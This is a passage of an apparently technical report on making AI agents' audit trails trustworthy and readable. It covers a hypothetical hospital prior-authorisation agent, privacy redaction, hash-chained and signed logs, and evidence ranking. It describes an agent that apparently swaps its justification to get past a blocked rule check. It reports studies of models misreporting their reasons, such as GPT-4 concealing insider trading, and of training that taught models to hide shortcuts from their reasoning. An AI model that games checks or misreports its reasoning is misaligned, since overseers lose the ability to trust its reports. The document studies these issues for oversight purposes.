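None of these rules requires anyone to be able to reproduce a decision by running the model again. The closest is 21 CFR 11.10(a), which requires companies to validate their systems to ensure, among other things, "consistent intended performance". A company shows this by testing the system, and the system doesn't have to give the same answer every time. An agent whose drafts vary in wording could pass if every draft met the specification, and the company would not have to reproduce any particular past decision.

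These rules therefore allow a hospital to use a model that its provider may later withdraw, as long as the required logs survive. But complying with every applicable rule in the table doesn't guarantee a useful review. None of them requires the hospital to save the examination note as the agent received it, so the hospital could still be unable to tell whether the patient's leg weakness was real.

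### What a full record copies

Privacy law is an obstacle to saving everything an agent does. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes software that records an agent's model calls, tool calls and routing decisions. The paper warns that such a recording copies prompts, the agent's state and tool-call arguments, and may contain secrets or personal data.

In the scan case, the recording would contain the patient's chart pages, the names of the doctor and the nurse, and perhaps the access token the agent used to open the chart. It may contain the same page several times, because a chart page from E2 is also in the model's input for each of the two drafts. Anyone who later has to remove that page must find every copy.

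The records also affect the nurse's privacy. Entry E6 shows that the approval came almost 62 minutes after the second draft, and a few hundred such entries would show how fast each nurse works. Article 26(7) of the EU AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace, but it does not regulate how managers may later use the timings.

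EU data protection law still applies to personal data processed under the AI Act, as the Omnibus restates, so a hospital cannot rely on the Act's logging requirement alone to justify the personal data it keeps. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose, a principle known as data minimisation. HIPAA has a similar "minimum necessary" standard. The standard exempts disclosures to a provider for treatment but applies to payment, which includes prior authorisation.

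Minimisation can require keeping data as well as leaving it out. A record kept to judge whether the request was justified is inadequate without the examination note, but it doesn't need the patient's home address. The rest of the chart is harder to classify, because the clinician may need it to notice a finding that the agent ignored. The best place for it is the medical record system, which the hospital has to maintain anyway. If that system preserves old versions, the trace can hold a pointer to the version of the chart that the agent saw.

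### Redacting before storage

Chronicle redacts sensitive text, by removing or masking it, before it writes anything to storage, and preserves the structure that its tests rely on. This suits its purpose of letting engineers check whether a code change fixes a past failure. An engineer can check whether the agent called the payment tool, and whether a guard refused the call, without knowing the customer's name. Chawla and Koul measured the overhead and repeatability of their recordings on six small incidents with simulated models, so their results don't show how much personal data the redaction would miss in a real chart.

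A clinician needs more than the structure. Suppose the examination note in the scan case read:

> 14 March. New weakness lifting the left foot, 4 out of 5 on examination. Not present on 9 January. Earlier query of Guillain-Barré syndrome. Dr Lindqvist.

Software that strips names and dates might store this instead:

> [DATE]. New weakness lifting the left foot, 4 out of 5 on examination. Not present on [DATE]. Earlier query of [NAME] syndrome. Dr [NAME].

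The clinician can still see that a doctor examined the patient and found weakness. But the note might be three days or three years old, so the clinician can't tell whether the "new" weakness is recent. The filter also treated Guillain-Barré, a diagnosis, as a person's name. Guillain-Barré syndrome damages nerves outside the spinal cord and can weaken the legs, so the clinician has to rule it out as another explanation. A stricter filter that removed all health information would leave only the fact that the agent had read a note.

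Better redaction reduces the damage. The software could replace each date in the note with the number of days before the request, such as "3 days before request" and "67 days before request", and check names against a list of diagnoses before removing them. But someone has to foresee what a reviewer will need, and whatever is removed is permanently lost unless the original is kept elsewhere.

The compliance officer loses much less from redaction. If the software computes the fingerprints of the drafts before it redacts them, the code 7c20 still appears in E5, E6 and E7, so the officer can establish that the hospital sent the text the nurse approved. If it computes them afterwards, two drafts that differ only in names or dates could have the same fingerprint, and a match would prove little.

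### Redacting at viewing

The alternative is to store the full text and mask it when someone opens the record. The clinician sees the complete note, while an engineer looking into the delay sees only times and tool names. The mask can also be lifted later if a complaint raises an unexpected question.

Masking text only when someone views it leaves the original in storage, where a thief, a careless administrator or a fault in the viewing software can expose it. A hospital that sent 200 requests a day and kept the traces for six months would hold chart extracts from about 36,000 requests, outside the system built to protect them. Unmasked copies could also reach backups and any outside monitoring service that receives the traces. Redacting the text before storage limits what a breach can reveal, even when someone has the underlying files.

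The hospital can use different methods for different parts of the record. It should never store passwords or access tokens, because no reviewer needs them and someone who stole a token could open more charts. The insurer's policy and the rule set contain no patient data, so the hospital can save them in full. The choice is difficult only for the chart text and the drafts. The case for keeping their full text in a well-protected store is stronger, because without it the clinician often cannot review them.

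| Part of the scan record | In the main audit trail | Full text | Who can open the full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access token | Only the fact that the agent used one | Not kept | Nobody |
| Policy 7 and rule set 31 | Version and fingerprint | Ordinary storage | Any reviewer |
| Chart pages and examination note | Fingerprint and pointer to the chart version | Protected store | Clinical reviewer |
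| Drafts 1 and 2 | Fingerprints | Protected store | Clinical reviewer, and compliance for a named case |
| Nurse's identity | Staff number 117 | Staff directory | Compliance |

#### Limiting access

The last column is an example of role-based access, in which permission depends on a person's job. The protected store needs its own access log, because a compliance officer checking who opened a patient's chart will also want to know who opened the copy.

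The Omnibus lets organisations process especially sensitive data, such as health data, to detect and correct bias in AI systems. Its conditions could serve as a model for audit records. They include pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes), documented access for authorised people only, and deletion when the work is done or the retention period ends. The permission covers only bias work, so a hospital cannot use it to justify keeping charts for audits. One condition, that no other party may have access to the data, would not suit an audit trail because an outside auditor may need to see the examination note.

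#### Deleting on schedule

Storing the text separately from the fingerprints also makes deletion easier. The hospital can delete the chart pages and drafts after a fixed period and keep the small entries in the main trail for longer. The compliance officer could then still see that the fingerprints in E6 and E7 match, but nobody could read the original text.

A fingerprint can reveal deleted text if the text was short or predictable. Someone who suspected that an entry recorded either "four weeks" or "six weeks" could compute the fingerprint of each and see which one matched. To prevent this, the software can add a long random number to the text before computing the fingerprint, store the number with the text and delete both together. It has to use the same number for the second draft, the approved text and the sent text, or their fingerprints will differ even when the texts are identical.

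The text of each run also has to be deleted from backups. One way to do this is to encrypt each run's text with its own key and destroy the key when the retention period ends, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once. Any copy that left the hospital unencrypted, for example to a monitoring service, has to be deleted separately.

Six months is often too short a time to keep logs. US group health plans must give patients at least 180 days to appeal after a refusal. If the agent sent the scan request on 5 January and the insurer refused it on 20 January, the patient could appeal until 19 July, but a US hospital that had adopted the EU's six-month minimum could have deleted the drafts on 5 July. The EU's AI Office, which supervises some AI systems directly, can impose a fine up to five years after an infringement, so a provider that deleted its logs after six months might have no evidence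 left to defend itself.

These examples support keeping the main trail longer, perhaps for several years, and the patient text for a shorter period that starts when the appeal period ends, not on the day of the run. The schedule also needs an exception for open cases. The AI Office can order the companies it supervises to retain data and documents, and a complaint or lawsuit can create a similar duty. If the deletion software cannot exempt a single run, the hospital will have to either stop all deletion or destroy the evidence in the one case someone has asked about.

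## How far a record can be trusted

Suppose a compliance officer opens the hospital's record of the scan run a year later. According to entry E6, staff number 117 approved the text with fingerprint 7c20 at 11:04:30. The officer has three reasons to doubt this. Somebody may have edited the entry since. The entry may have been wrong from the start, for example because the software logged an approval when the nurse had only opened the screen. Or the entry may be based only on a message from the agent saying it had approval.

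An entry may have been edited later, or it may have been false when the software wrote it, and these problems need different remedies. Cryptography deals well with later edits, but it can't correct an entry that was false from the start. A record that passes the strictest check for later edits may still contain only the agent's own claims.

### Detecting later changes

The simplest protection is append-only storage, which lets users add entries but not change or delete them. However, an administrator who can switch the protection off can edit E6 and switch it on again, leaving entries that look as sound as before. The four-level scale of Nian and colleagues therefore ranks append-only storage above no protection but below a hash chain, which makes an edit visible in the entries themselves.

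Sharif's draft builds the chain in four steps:

1. The software takes the complete previous entry, including any link and signature in it.
2. It writes the entry out in a fixed form, because the same data with its fields in another order would give a different fingerprint.
3. It computes the fingerprint with SHA-256, a standard function whose output is written as 64 characters.
4. It stores that fingerprint in the next entry, as a link.

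To verify the chain, a reviewer's software repeats the first three steps for each entry and compares the result with the link in the next entry.

Suppose someone changes the staff number in E6 from 117 to 204 to hide who approved the scan request. The table again uses four-character codes, this time for whole entries instead of the drafts.

| | As written | E6 altered | E6 altered, chain rebuilt |
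|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint of E5 | d3f4 | d3f4 | d3f4 |
| Link to E5, stored in E6 | d3f4 | d3f4 | d3f4 |
| Approver named in E6 | 117 | 204 | 204 |
| Fingerprint of E6 | 60be | 1c77 | 1c77 |
| Link to E6, stored in E7 | 60be | 60be | 1c77 |
| Fingerprint of E7 | a915 | a915 | f20a |
| Verification | Passes | Fails at E7 | Passes |

After the simple edit, the fingerprint of E6 no longer matches the link in E7, so verification fails at E7, one entry after the change. To avoid this, the editor would need a false entry with the old fingerprint. Finding one would be easy with four-character fingerprints, which have only 65,536 possible values, but nobody knows a practical way to do it with SHA-256.

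If a check fails, the compliance officer knows that something changed, but the hospital needs an untouched copy to find out what E6 used to contain. Nian and colleagues note that later reconstruction cannot repair altered records.

#### Rebuilding the chain

A hash chain's main weakness, shown in the last column of the table, is that anyone who can write to the whole file can change an event and rebuild the chain. The method for computing fingerprints is public, so they can edit E6, compute its new fingerprint, put that into E7 and continue to the end of the file. For a run of seven events, this takes a fraction of a second. Sharif acknowledges this for inserted false entries, which break the chain "unless the attacker can also modify all subsequent records".

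A digital signature closes this gap as long as the editor lacks the key. The signer uses a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The approval screen would compute the fingerprint of E6, sign it with its private key and store the signature in the entry. If someone then changed the staff number to 204, the old signature would no longer match, and the editor could not produce a new one. Nian and colleagues put signed records at the top of their scale because an outsider can verify them without relying on the system that produced them.

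Much then depends on who holds the key. The signing procedure in Sharif's draft uses the agent's own private key, so anyone who takes over the agent's machine could rebuild the chain and sign the false version. An agent that can read its key could do the same. Elsewhere in the draft, Sharif recommends that a recorder independent of the agent sign the log with the recorder's own key. A hospital should follow that advice and also keep the key away from the administrator who looks after the log.

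An outside copy works without any secret. The hospital sends the fingerprint of the latest entry to someone who has no access to the log and whose copy the hospital cannot change, such as a timestamping service. If it had sent a915 at 11:05, the rebuilt chain would end in f20a, and the mismatch would reveal the edit. But the copy protects only what existed when the hospital sent it. If the hospital sent one fingerprint each midnight, someone could edit E6 at three in the afternoon and rebuild the chain without causing a mismatch.

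#### Missing endings and permitted deletions

An auditor can't tell from a plain chain alone that its end is missing. If someone deletes E7, the entries up to E6 still verify, and the agent appears to have stopped after the approval. Ojewale and colleagues write that an auditor who recomputes the chain can confirm that nobody has cut it short, but this is true only if the auditor knows from another source how the chain ended. Sharif adds a closing entry with the number of entries and one fingerprint for the whole session. Someone could delete that entry too, and unless another party held a copy of the closing fingerprint, the remaining entries would look like a run that crashed.

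Deleting entries for privacy reasons creates another way to tamper with a record. When a hospital has to erase an entry, Sharif's draft replaces it with a placeholder that holds the original entry's fingerprint, so that checking software accepts the break in the chain. But anyone who can write a placeholder could erase an inconvenient approval and label the deletion a privacy request. Keeping patient text in a separate store avoids most of this problem, because deletions there don't alter the chain.

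#### A working design and its cost

Ojewale and colleagues combine these parts in three layers, which they call capture, store and use. In the capture layer, small programs attached to existing software write an entry whenever a listed event happens, and staff add approvals and waivers to the same log through a short form. The store adds each entry as a new line in a file, with a SHA-256 fingerprint computed from the entry's content and the previous entry's fingerprint. The first entry uses the fixed word "GENESIS" in place of a previous fingerprint. In the use layer, a checking function recomputes the fingerprints and reports whether the chain is intact, how many entries it checked and where it found the first mismatch.

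Each entry in this design also stores its own fingerprint, so a careless edit to E6 would make the check fail at E6. If the editor also corrected that fingerprint, the check would fail at E7 instead. The demonstration software keeps the chain in an ordinary file, so someone could rebuild it. Ojewale and colleagues list signatures, write-once storage and outside timestamps as stronger options for organisations that need them. They designed the log mainly around the training and deployment of models. As Nian and colleagues point out, the log's event types do not include an agent's tool calls or retries, so a hospital would have to add entries such as the blocked draft in E4.

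Writing signed, chained records adds little delay. Nian and colleagues cite measurements of Aegis, a program that inspects an agent's tool calls before they run and writes such records. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than about 23 milliseconds to 99% of them. These figures cover the whole inspection, including a network round trip and a policy check, so they don't show how long chaining and signing take alone. By comparison, a model call typically takes between one and thirty seconds, and the nurse's approval in the scan case took an hour.

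Speed is therefore a poor reason to leave records unprotected, yet only two of the approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed offered any protection of this kind. The larger burden is probably organisational, because somebody has to look after the keys, send the outside copies and check the chain regularly. The 8.3 milliseconds don't include that work.

### How a perfect chain can protect a false entry

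A chain protects an entry only after the software has written it. Suppose the agent can write to the log and adds E6 itself, because it mistook a nurse's message, "thanks, will look", for an approval. The false entry gets a fingerprint and a link like any other, and every later check passes. A signature would make the false entry look even more trustworthy.

A chain also doesn't reveal events that were never logged. Ojewale and colleagues claim only that a successful check shows the timeline is "complete relative to the stored log", which may still omit parts of the run.

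#### Recording outside the agent's reach

The best defence is to have something other than the agent write the entries. Sharif's draft distinguishes self-recording, in which the agent logs its own actions, from independent recording by a separate component, such as a gateway that all the agent's traffic passes through, a process that runs beside the agent, or an external monitor. The draft allows self-recording where an agent has no verified identity or has only vouched for itself. Once an outside authority has vouched for the agent, the draft recommends but does not require independent recording.

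A recorder can be independent of the agent but still belong to the company that sells the agent. If one supplier runs both the agent and the gateway that keeps the log, the supplier may well prefer a log without blocked drafts. Sharif's claim that an independent recorder "has no incentive to omit or alter records" is therefore too generous.

An independent recorder also sees only what passes through it. In the scan case, the hospital would need several:

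| Entry | Suitable writer | What the writer cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| E2, reading the chart | Medical record system | Which pages reached the model |
| E4a and E5, the drafts | Gateway between the scaffold and the model | Whether the chart supports the draft |
| E4b, the block | Rule check | Drafts that the agent never submitted for checking |
| E6, the approval | Approval screen, under the nurse's own login | Whether the nurse read the text |
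| E7, the sending | Submission tool | Requests that left by another route |

With this arrangement, the agent doesn't need write access to any of the logs. The reviewer can also compare the logs, as in Zhao's email example. Agreement between them is weaker evidence when they share a source, for instance if the approval screen and the submission tool both took the staff number from a form the agent had filled in.

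#### Proving that the approval came first

Sharif's draft requires high-risk systems to write two entries for any action that changes something outside the agent, one recording the permission before the action and one recording the result afterwards. An entry written afterwards can't show that permission came first. The software that writes the entries also labels them, so it could label an entry "before" when it was written after the action. The draft forbids this, but a chain check wouldn't detect it.

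An outside timestamp is better evidence. A timestamping service signs an entry's fingerprint together with the time on its own clock, which proves that the entry existed by then. If the service had stamped E6, the approval entry, at 11:04:31 and the insurer's system had logged the request's arrival at 11:04:33, the compliance officer would know that the entry existed before the request arrived, even if the hospital's clocks were wrong. The officer would want to confirm that the two outside clocks agreed to within a second or so. The timestamp would not prove that the nurse had approved anything, so the officer would still depend on the approval screen for that.

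### Ranking evidence by its source

In Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, the concern is trading agents, but their way of grading evidence applies just as well to a hospital. They borrow it from financial auditing, where an auditor gives less weight to what a company's managers say than to a letter from the company's bank. There are five levels, here from weakest to strongest:

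| Level | What it includes | Example from the scan case |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | Stated reasoning and confidence | The reasoning that the model wrote before the second draft |
| Internal records | Logs of orders, tool calls and memory | Entries E1 to E7 |
| Re-performance and stress testing | Repeating the work, with the same inputs or altered ones | Running the rule check again on the first draft |
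| Model inspection | Examining activity inside the model | Seldom open to a hospital, which rarely has access to the model's internals |
| Outside confirmation | Records from a party that the agent does not control | The insurer's copy of the request |

Ren and colleagues conclude from this order that nobody should sign off a stage of the work on the agent's account alone, and that each stage needs at least one source of evidence that the agent does not control. They also treat any record that the agent can rewrite afterwards as self-report, "however detailed it is". An E6 that the agent could edit would therefore drop from the second level to the first.

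The paper illustrates the order with an invented trade. A trading agent reads an altered headline about the chip maker NVIDIA, stores the belief that the outlook is positive, and buys shares on two later days. It gives as its reason, with 90% confidence, that the upgrade "signals upside". The agent's books show 3,000 shares, but the broker's statement shows 2,800 because the broker filled only 800 of the last 1,000 ordered. The news feed's archive doesn't contain the headline the agent read. A reviewer who read only the agent's explanation would find it coherent and would miss both the altered headline and the wrong share count.

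The order suits general questions about an agent better than questions about a single past event. Rerunning the rule check on the first draft could confirm that the block was correct, but it could not show that a nurse approved the second draft. An entry from the approval screen, though two levels from the bottom, is better evidence of that approval than any number of reruns. Outside confirmation also has limits, since the insurer's copy shows which text arrived but not whether the patient's leg was weak. The best source for that is the examination note, which a doctor wrote without the agent. A reviewer should therefore decide which fact is in dispute before asking which available source had direct access to it.

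Published studies of trading agents rarely keep the kinds of record that rank highest here. Ren and colleagues checked what each study recorded and found that reasoning text and time-stamped inputs were the most common. Records from outside parties, records of human approvals, and links between an order and the intention behind it each appeared in only a handful of studies. No study kept everything needed to reconstruct one decision. Ren and colleagues call this count provisional, partly because they could read only summaries of some of the studies, but the gap is too wide for a few corrections to close.

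#### A second model's summary

A hospital may want another AI model to read the logs and report on them, since nobody can read 200 traces a day. Ren and colleagues warn that such a report is another unsupported account unless each finding cites the records behind it. They propose that ordinary software produce the records and comparisons, and that the reviewing model have read-only access. They also propose that it come from a different model family from the agent, because a model of the same family might share the agent's blind spots. A person then checks the cited records instead of the summary.

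Evidence for caution comes from ReguSim, a trading simulation by Luo and colleagues (2026), in which language models that monitored other agents relied partly on names that gave away each agent's role. Without those names, their detection score fell by 8 to 18 points, and a simple conventional detector did better than the models.

### When stated reasons and actions come apart

The agent's explanation is the only source that describes why the agent acted, but it ranks last because researchers have repeatedly found explanations that don't match the behaviour. Ren and colleagues collect several cases.

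In the *Strategic Deception* experiment, researchers put GPT-4 in the role of a trader under pressure to perform and gave it inside information. Most of the time GPT-4 used this information to trade, and its reports to its manager usually offered some other reason. The strongest instruction against illegal trading reduced such trades almost to zero. GPT-4 is an old model, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents. But the reviewer in the scan case is in the same position as an auditor reading GPT-4's false report to its manager, which was complete and plausible and contained nothing that would have prompted the auditor to look further.

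An agent's explanation can differ from what influenced its answer even when there is no apparent concealment. AlMarri and colleagues (2025) had models classify financial data and explain which inputs had mattered. The explanations did not match the measured influence of the inputs on the answers. In the scan case, the agent might cite the examination note, with no apparent intent to mislead, when the main influence on the second draft was the list of qualifying symptoms in the insurer's policy. A clinician could not detect this by reading the explanation.

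Compliant language is also an unreliable guide. In ReguSim, Luo and colleagues recorded what each agent said separately from the orders it tried to place, and found that agents could cite the rules and sound compliant without placing compliant orders. Similarly, an authorisation request may quote the policy accurately but misdescribe the patient. Stated confidence does not help much either. In Alpha Arena, a contest in which six models traded cryptocurrency with real money, the models gave a justification and a confidence score for each trade, and the scores did not track the results.

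In Lee and Park's (2026) study of agents that set prices, the agent that colluded most was open about its intention to cooperate, though its reasoning was unfaithful in other respects. The agent with the most faithful reasoning still kept its prices above the competitive level. Honest reasoning and good conduct are evidently separate properties, so a reviewer cannot infer one from the other.

#### How training can make reasoning misleading

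Some of these mismatches may come from how developers train models. Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, from an analysis of incentives, that training for reward can favour motivated reasoning even when the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning. The effect can be measured when the reward does depend on it.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning during training. Shortcuts here are ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

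Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run in which words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more frequent. Someone who judged the model by its reasoning would have seen an improvement while its behaviour was getting worse. In a comparable run where the model's thoughts were no longer visible to the grading, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the grading penalty probably caused the drop. The percentages come from a small run that did not feed into any released model, and they may not carry over exactly to other runs.

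Like Google, Anthropic has made this mistake, and more than once, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, another name for written reasoning). Redwood Research warns that investigators may mistake bad behaviour for an honest error because the reasoning hid the intention. Later models that learn from such reasoning could also learn to hide their intentions.

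Changes in how models work could weaken the link further. The post *anthropic has some alignment problems* relays a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI uses a technique called recurrent depth, which can make written reasoning less faithful. The Information reported no sign of the problem so far in OpenAI's Astra model. A hospital can seldom find out how its model was trained, so it would be unwise to base a review procedure on the assumption that the model's reasoning is faithful.

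### What written reasoning is still good for

An agent's written reasoning is still worth saving because it is a good source of leads. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers had one language model read another's reasoning during coding tasks and look for signs of cheating. They found that this could be far more effective than watching the agent's actions and outputs alone, and that the monitoring model could be weaker than the agent.

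There is reason to expect this on hard tasks, because if a model cannot solve a problem without writing out intermediate steps, those steps have to contain the information it relies on. Google DeepMind's alignment team, in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026), points out that this argument doesn't guarantee that people can understand the steps. In practice, though, models tend to reason in ordinary language because they learned from human text. The argument is also weaker for easy steps, which a model can do without writing anything down. Replacing one qualifying symptom with another in a short draft is probably one of these.

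Google's accidental experiment also supports using a model's reasoning as a source of leads. Even at the end of training, the model still mentioned 63.6% of its shortcuts. An investigator who searched the reasoning would have found most of them, but would have missed more than a third by assuming that the model took only the shortcuts it mentioned.

A reviewer may therefore use an agent's written reasoning to decide where to look, but should not base a finding on it. Wherever the reasoning appears in a report, the reviewer should label it as the agent's own account. An apparent admission deserves more attention than a denial, but it also needs checking, because a model can be wrong when it admits to something as well as when it denies it.

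The scan case shows how this would work. Operations staff want to know whether the agent found a real symptom after the block or tried whatever would get past the check. Suppose the trace includes the reasoning that the model wrote before the second draft:

| What the reasoning contains | What the reviewer may conclude | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| A plan to find any symptom that would pass | The second draft needs a close look | The examination note, and second drafts from other runs |
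| A reference to leg weakness in the note of 14 March | Nothing yet about the patient | The note itself, in the version that the agent read |
| No mention of the block | Nothing | Whether the block message was in the model's input |

The first row does not prove that the request was wrong. The agent may have looked for any excuse and found a genuine one, in which case the clinician would still find that the chart supports the scan. Similarly, if no examination note exists, reasoning text that describes a careful second reading of the chart does not justify the request.

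Operations staff can investigate the agent's motive without relying on its explanation. They could collect every run in which the check blocked a first draft and have a clinician compare the second drafts with the charts. If the second drafts cited symptoms the charts didn't support far more often than first drafts that passed, the hospital would have good evidence that blocks lead the agent to make excuses.

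## Making one record readable to compliance, operations and clinical staff

A trace lists events chronologically, which is little help to a clinician who starts from a claim, in this case that the patient has new leg weakness. A search for "weakness" in the scan run would find the insurer's list of qualifying signs, the examination note and the second draft, some of them several times, but only the note is evidence about the patient.

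*VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty at the bank BNP Paribas, where engineers test language models and other staff approve them. When a reviewer asked which tests one model's score of 0.50 for disclosing that it is an AI was based on, someone had to scan a 209-line log to find the ten responses, although the files already contained every fact needed.

### From a claim back to its evidence

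Kim and colleagues built the software LEDGER to spare reviewers this search. It runs beside a coding agent and turns the agent's session into a graph, a set of items joined by labelled links:

1. LEDGER copies the session's transcript unchanged. It also logs when the agent receives a request, uses a tool, asks for permission or stops.
2. An ordinary program sorts the transcript into trace records, such as a message or a tool call. Each keeps its place in the order and a link to the original line. The program also notes lines that are missing or unfamiliar.
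3. A language model, called the tracer, groups related trace records into evidence nodes. A tool call and its result, for example, form one node. Files, tables and other objects that a person can open become artifact nodes.
4. The tracer groups evidence nodes into workflow nodes, which represent phases of the work: context, plan, inspect, execute, validate and claim.
5. The tracer adds links of six types: "frames", "uses", "produces", "informs", "checked_by" and "supports".

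A reviewer can then start at a claim, follow the "supports" links back to a document or action, and open the trace records underneath. For the scan case, the graph might contain these parts:

| Part of the graph | Example from the scan case | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Trace record | The call that opened the chart in E2 | Captured |
| Evidence node | That call together with the text it returned | Model's grouping |
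| Artifact node | The examination note | Model's reading of the tool call |
| Workflow node | "Inspect", covering E2 and E3 | Model's grouping |
| "checked_by" link | From the first draft to the rule check in E4 | Model's interpretation |
| "supports" link | From the examination note to the claim of leg weakness | Model's interpretation |

Kim and colleagues say that only the trace records can be relied on by themselves, and that the tracer's groupings and links can be incomplete, unstable or wrong. This matters most for "supports" links, because the clinician has to decide whether the note supports the claim, and the link is a model's answer to that question. The link is useful for finding the passage, but a clinician who accepts it as fact is relying on the model's answer instead of reviewing the claim.

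Ordinary software can draw a "checked_by" link without a model if the rule check logs the fingerprint of each draft it reads. In the scan run, that software would link the check to draft 3e9b and show no check for draft 7c20. A model might link the check to both drafts, because the input for 7c20 included the block message. Kim and colleagues recommend replacing inferred links with verifiable ones wherever possible.

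Until then, the display should mark which links a model inferred. Quériaux and colleagues learned this from an internal review at the bank, where a reviewer mistook a score from a simpler substitute test for the real measurement because the screen showed both the same way. Their software now labels scores from substitute tests.

Kim and colleagues demonstrated LEDGER on two sessions, one analysing air-pollution readings and the other adding a function to NetworkX, a Python library. In the NetworkX session, the agent's first version passed its tests. The agent then looked at how existing functions handle missing nodes, added a safeguard and ran a second test. Its final status mentioned one passing run, while LEDGER's graph showed which behaviour each test had covered. The demonstration doesn't show whether the graph helps reviewers find more errors, because Kim and colleagues did not test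 it with reviewers.

### Three views of the scan run

The hospital could build three sheets from the scan run's entries, one for each profession. The last column of each sheet would name the source entry and, on a screen, link to it.

#### Compliance: one row per rule

Suppose the hospital has four rules for the agent.

| Rule | What the record shows | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent opens only the chart of the patient in the request | The same patient in both entries | Kept | E1, E2 |
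| Only text that a nurse approved leaves the hospital | Approved 7c20, sent 7c20 | Kept | E6, E7 |
| Approval comes before sending | 11:04:30, then 11:04:33 | Kept | E6, E7 |
| Every draft passes the rule check before a nurse sees it | Draft 1 blocked, no entry for a check of draft 2 | Undecidable | E4b, E5, E6 |

The summary "the agent kept every rule that could be checked" would be true, but a compliance officer who read only that would not learn that the check of the second draft is missing.

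In *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, Ferris and Bonilla (2026) found the same error on a working healthcare platform that an operator without software training had built with coding agents. One report's pass rate included only checks that had returned a result, so missing checks dropped out of the total. By that method, the scan run would score three out of three, or 100%. The sheet should instead show that, of four rules, three were kept, none were broken and one was undecidable.

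#### Operations: a timeline of retries and waits

| Time | Event | Since the previous event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Draft 1 gives six weeks of physiotherapy as the reason | – | E4a |
| 10:02:12 | Rule check blocks draft 1, because the chart gives four weeks | 1 second | E4b |
| 10:02:48 | Draft 2 gives leg weakness as the reason | 36 seconds | E5 |
| 11:04:30 | Nurse approves draft 2 | 61 minutes 42 seconds | E6 |
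| 11:04:33 | Submission tool sends draft 2 | 3 seconds | E7 |

The run took 62 minutes and 22 seconds from the first draft to sending, and all but 40 seconds of that was the wait for approval. Speeding up the agent would therefore save almost no time. The timeline can't show whether the draft sat in a queue or the nurse spent an hour reviewing it. To show that, the approval screen would also have to log when the nurse opened the draft.

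After the failed check, the agent dropped physiotherapy as its reason and gave another. A corrected draft would have given four weeks of physiotherapy, which is too short for the insurer's policy. The timeline needs to state the reason in each draft, because a reader who saw only "draft 2 written" could wrongly conclude that the agent had corrected its draft.

Automatic labels can mislead in a similar way. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) reports an audit of programs that label agents' behaviour on arithmetic and chemistry tasks. The labels could be correct under the programs' own rules and still misrepresent the trace. In the scan case, a program might mark the block in E4b as "resolved" because no later block followed, though perhaps none followed because nothing checked the second draft.

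#### The clinician: each claim beside its passage

Suppose that, according to the second draft, the patient has new weakness in the left leg, a doctor found it on examination, and it comes from the lower spine.

| Claim in the request | Passage in the chart | What the clinician decides | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weakness in the left leg | "New weakness lifting the left foot" and "Not present on 9 January" | Whether this meets the policy | Note of 14 March, read in E2 |
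| Found on examination | "4 out of 5 on examination" | Whether the examination was adequate | Note of 14 March, read in E2 |
| Comes from the lower spine | No supporting passage, but "Earlier query of Guillain-Barré syndrome" | Whether another cause is likely | Note of 14 March, read in E2 |

The sentence "the chart documents new leg weakness" would be accurate, but a clinician who relied on it would miss the other possible cause mentioned in the same note. Software that looks only for supporting passages could easily produce that sentence. The search should also look for passages that count against each claim, and the link should open the whole note, not just the highlighted words. The clinician also needs access to the rest of the chart, because a model chose the passages.

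### Existing designs and what their developers tested

Quériaux and colleagues built VERA, a dashboard with separate views for responsible-AI, cybersecurity and data-science reviewers. Each view shows only the results that role is accountable for. A reviewer can open any score to see the tests behind it and one of the model's responses.

Every document exported from VERA also names the run it came from. Staff at the bank had been writing such documents after the tests, so a document could describe an earlier run than the one under review. VERA shows test results for language models, not traces of agents, but the hospital could adopt the same practice. If each of the three sheets included the run's identifier and the fingerprint of its last entry, anyone could confirm that they came from the same record.

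#### Compliance evidence that software can read

The compliance sheet could also be written in a format that other software can check, such as OSCAL (Open Security Controls Assessment Language), a NIST format for security rules and the results of checking them. FedRAMP, the US government's authorisation programme for cloud services, requires OSCAL.

*Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) adds 16 properties to OSCAL for AI systems. These include a rule's threshold, the justification for that threshold and the risk the rule addresses. The paper's software checks each rule, records an observation, and turns it into a finding of "satisfied" or "not satisfied". If a rule fails, the software also adds an entry to a plan for fixing the problem.

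In the scan case, the approval rule would be recorded as a control, the matching fingerprints in E6 and E7 as an observation, and "satisfied" as the finding. An auditor's software could then go through 200 requests a day without anyone opening a trace. But the hospital would need a third possible finding for the rule about checking every draft. The record can't show whether that rule was followed, and either of the two existing findings would misstate that.

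Cilla Ugarte and colleagues tried the format on a credit-scoring model and on a model that outlines body structures in CT scans. They leave language models to future work, and the first author founded the company that maintains the software. A reviewer needs the data behind a finding, because the word "satisfied" alone can hide a discrepancy like the one in their credit-scoring results. The credit-scoring rule compares how often women and men receive a favourable outcome, and requires a ratio above 0.80. The main results give 0.818, a pass, while the breakdown by group gives 0.787, which would fail. The two figures may come from different portions of the data, but the paper does not explain the difference.

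#### Clinical designs

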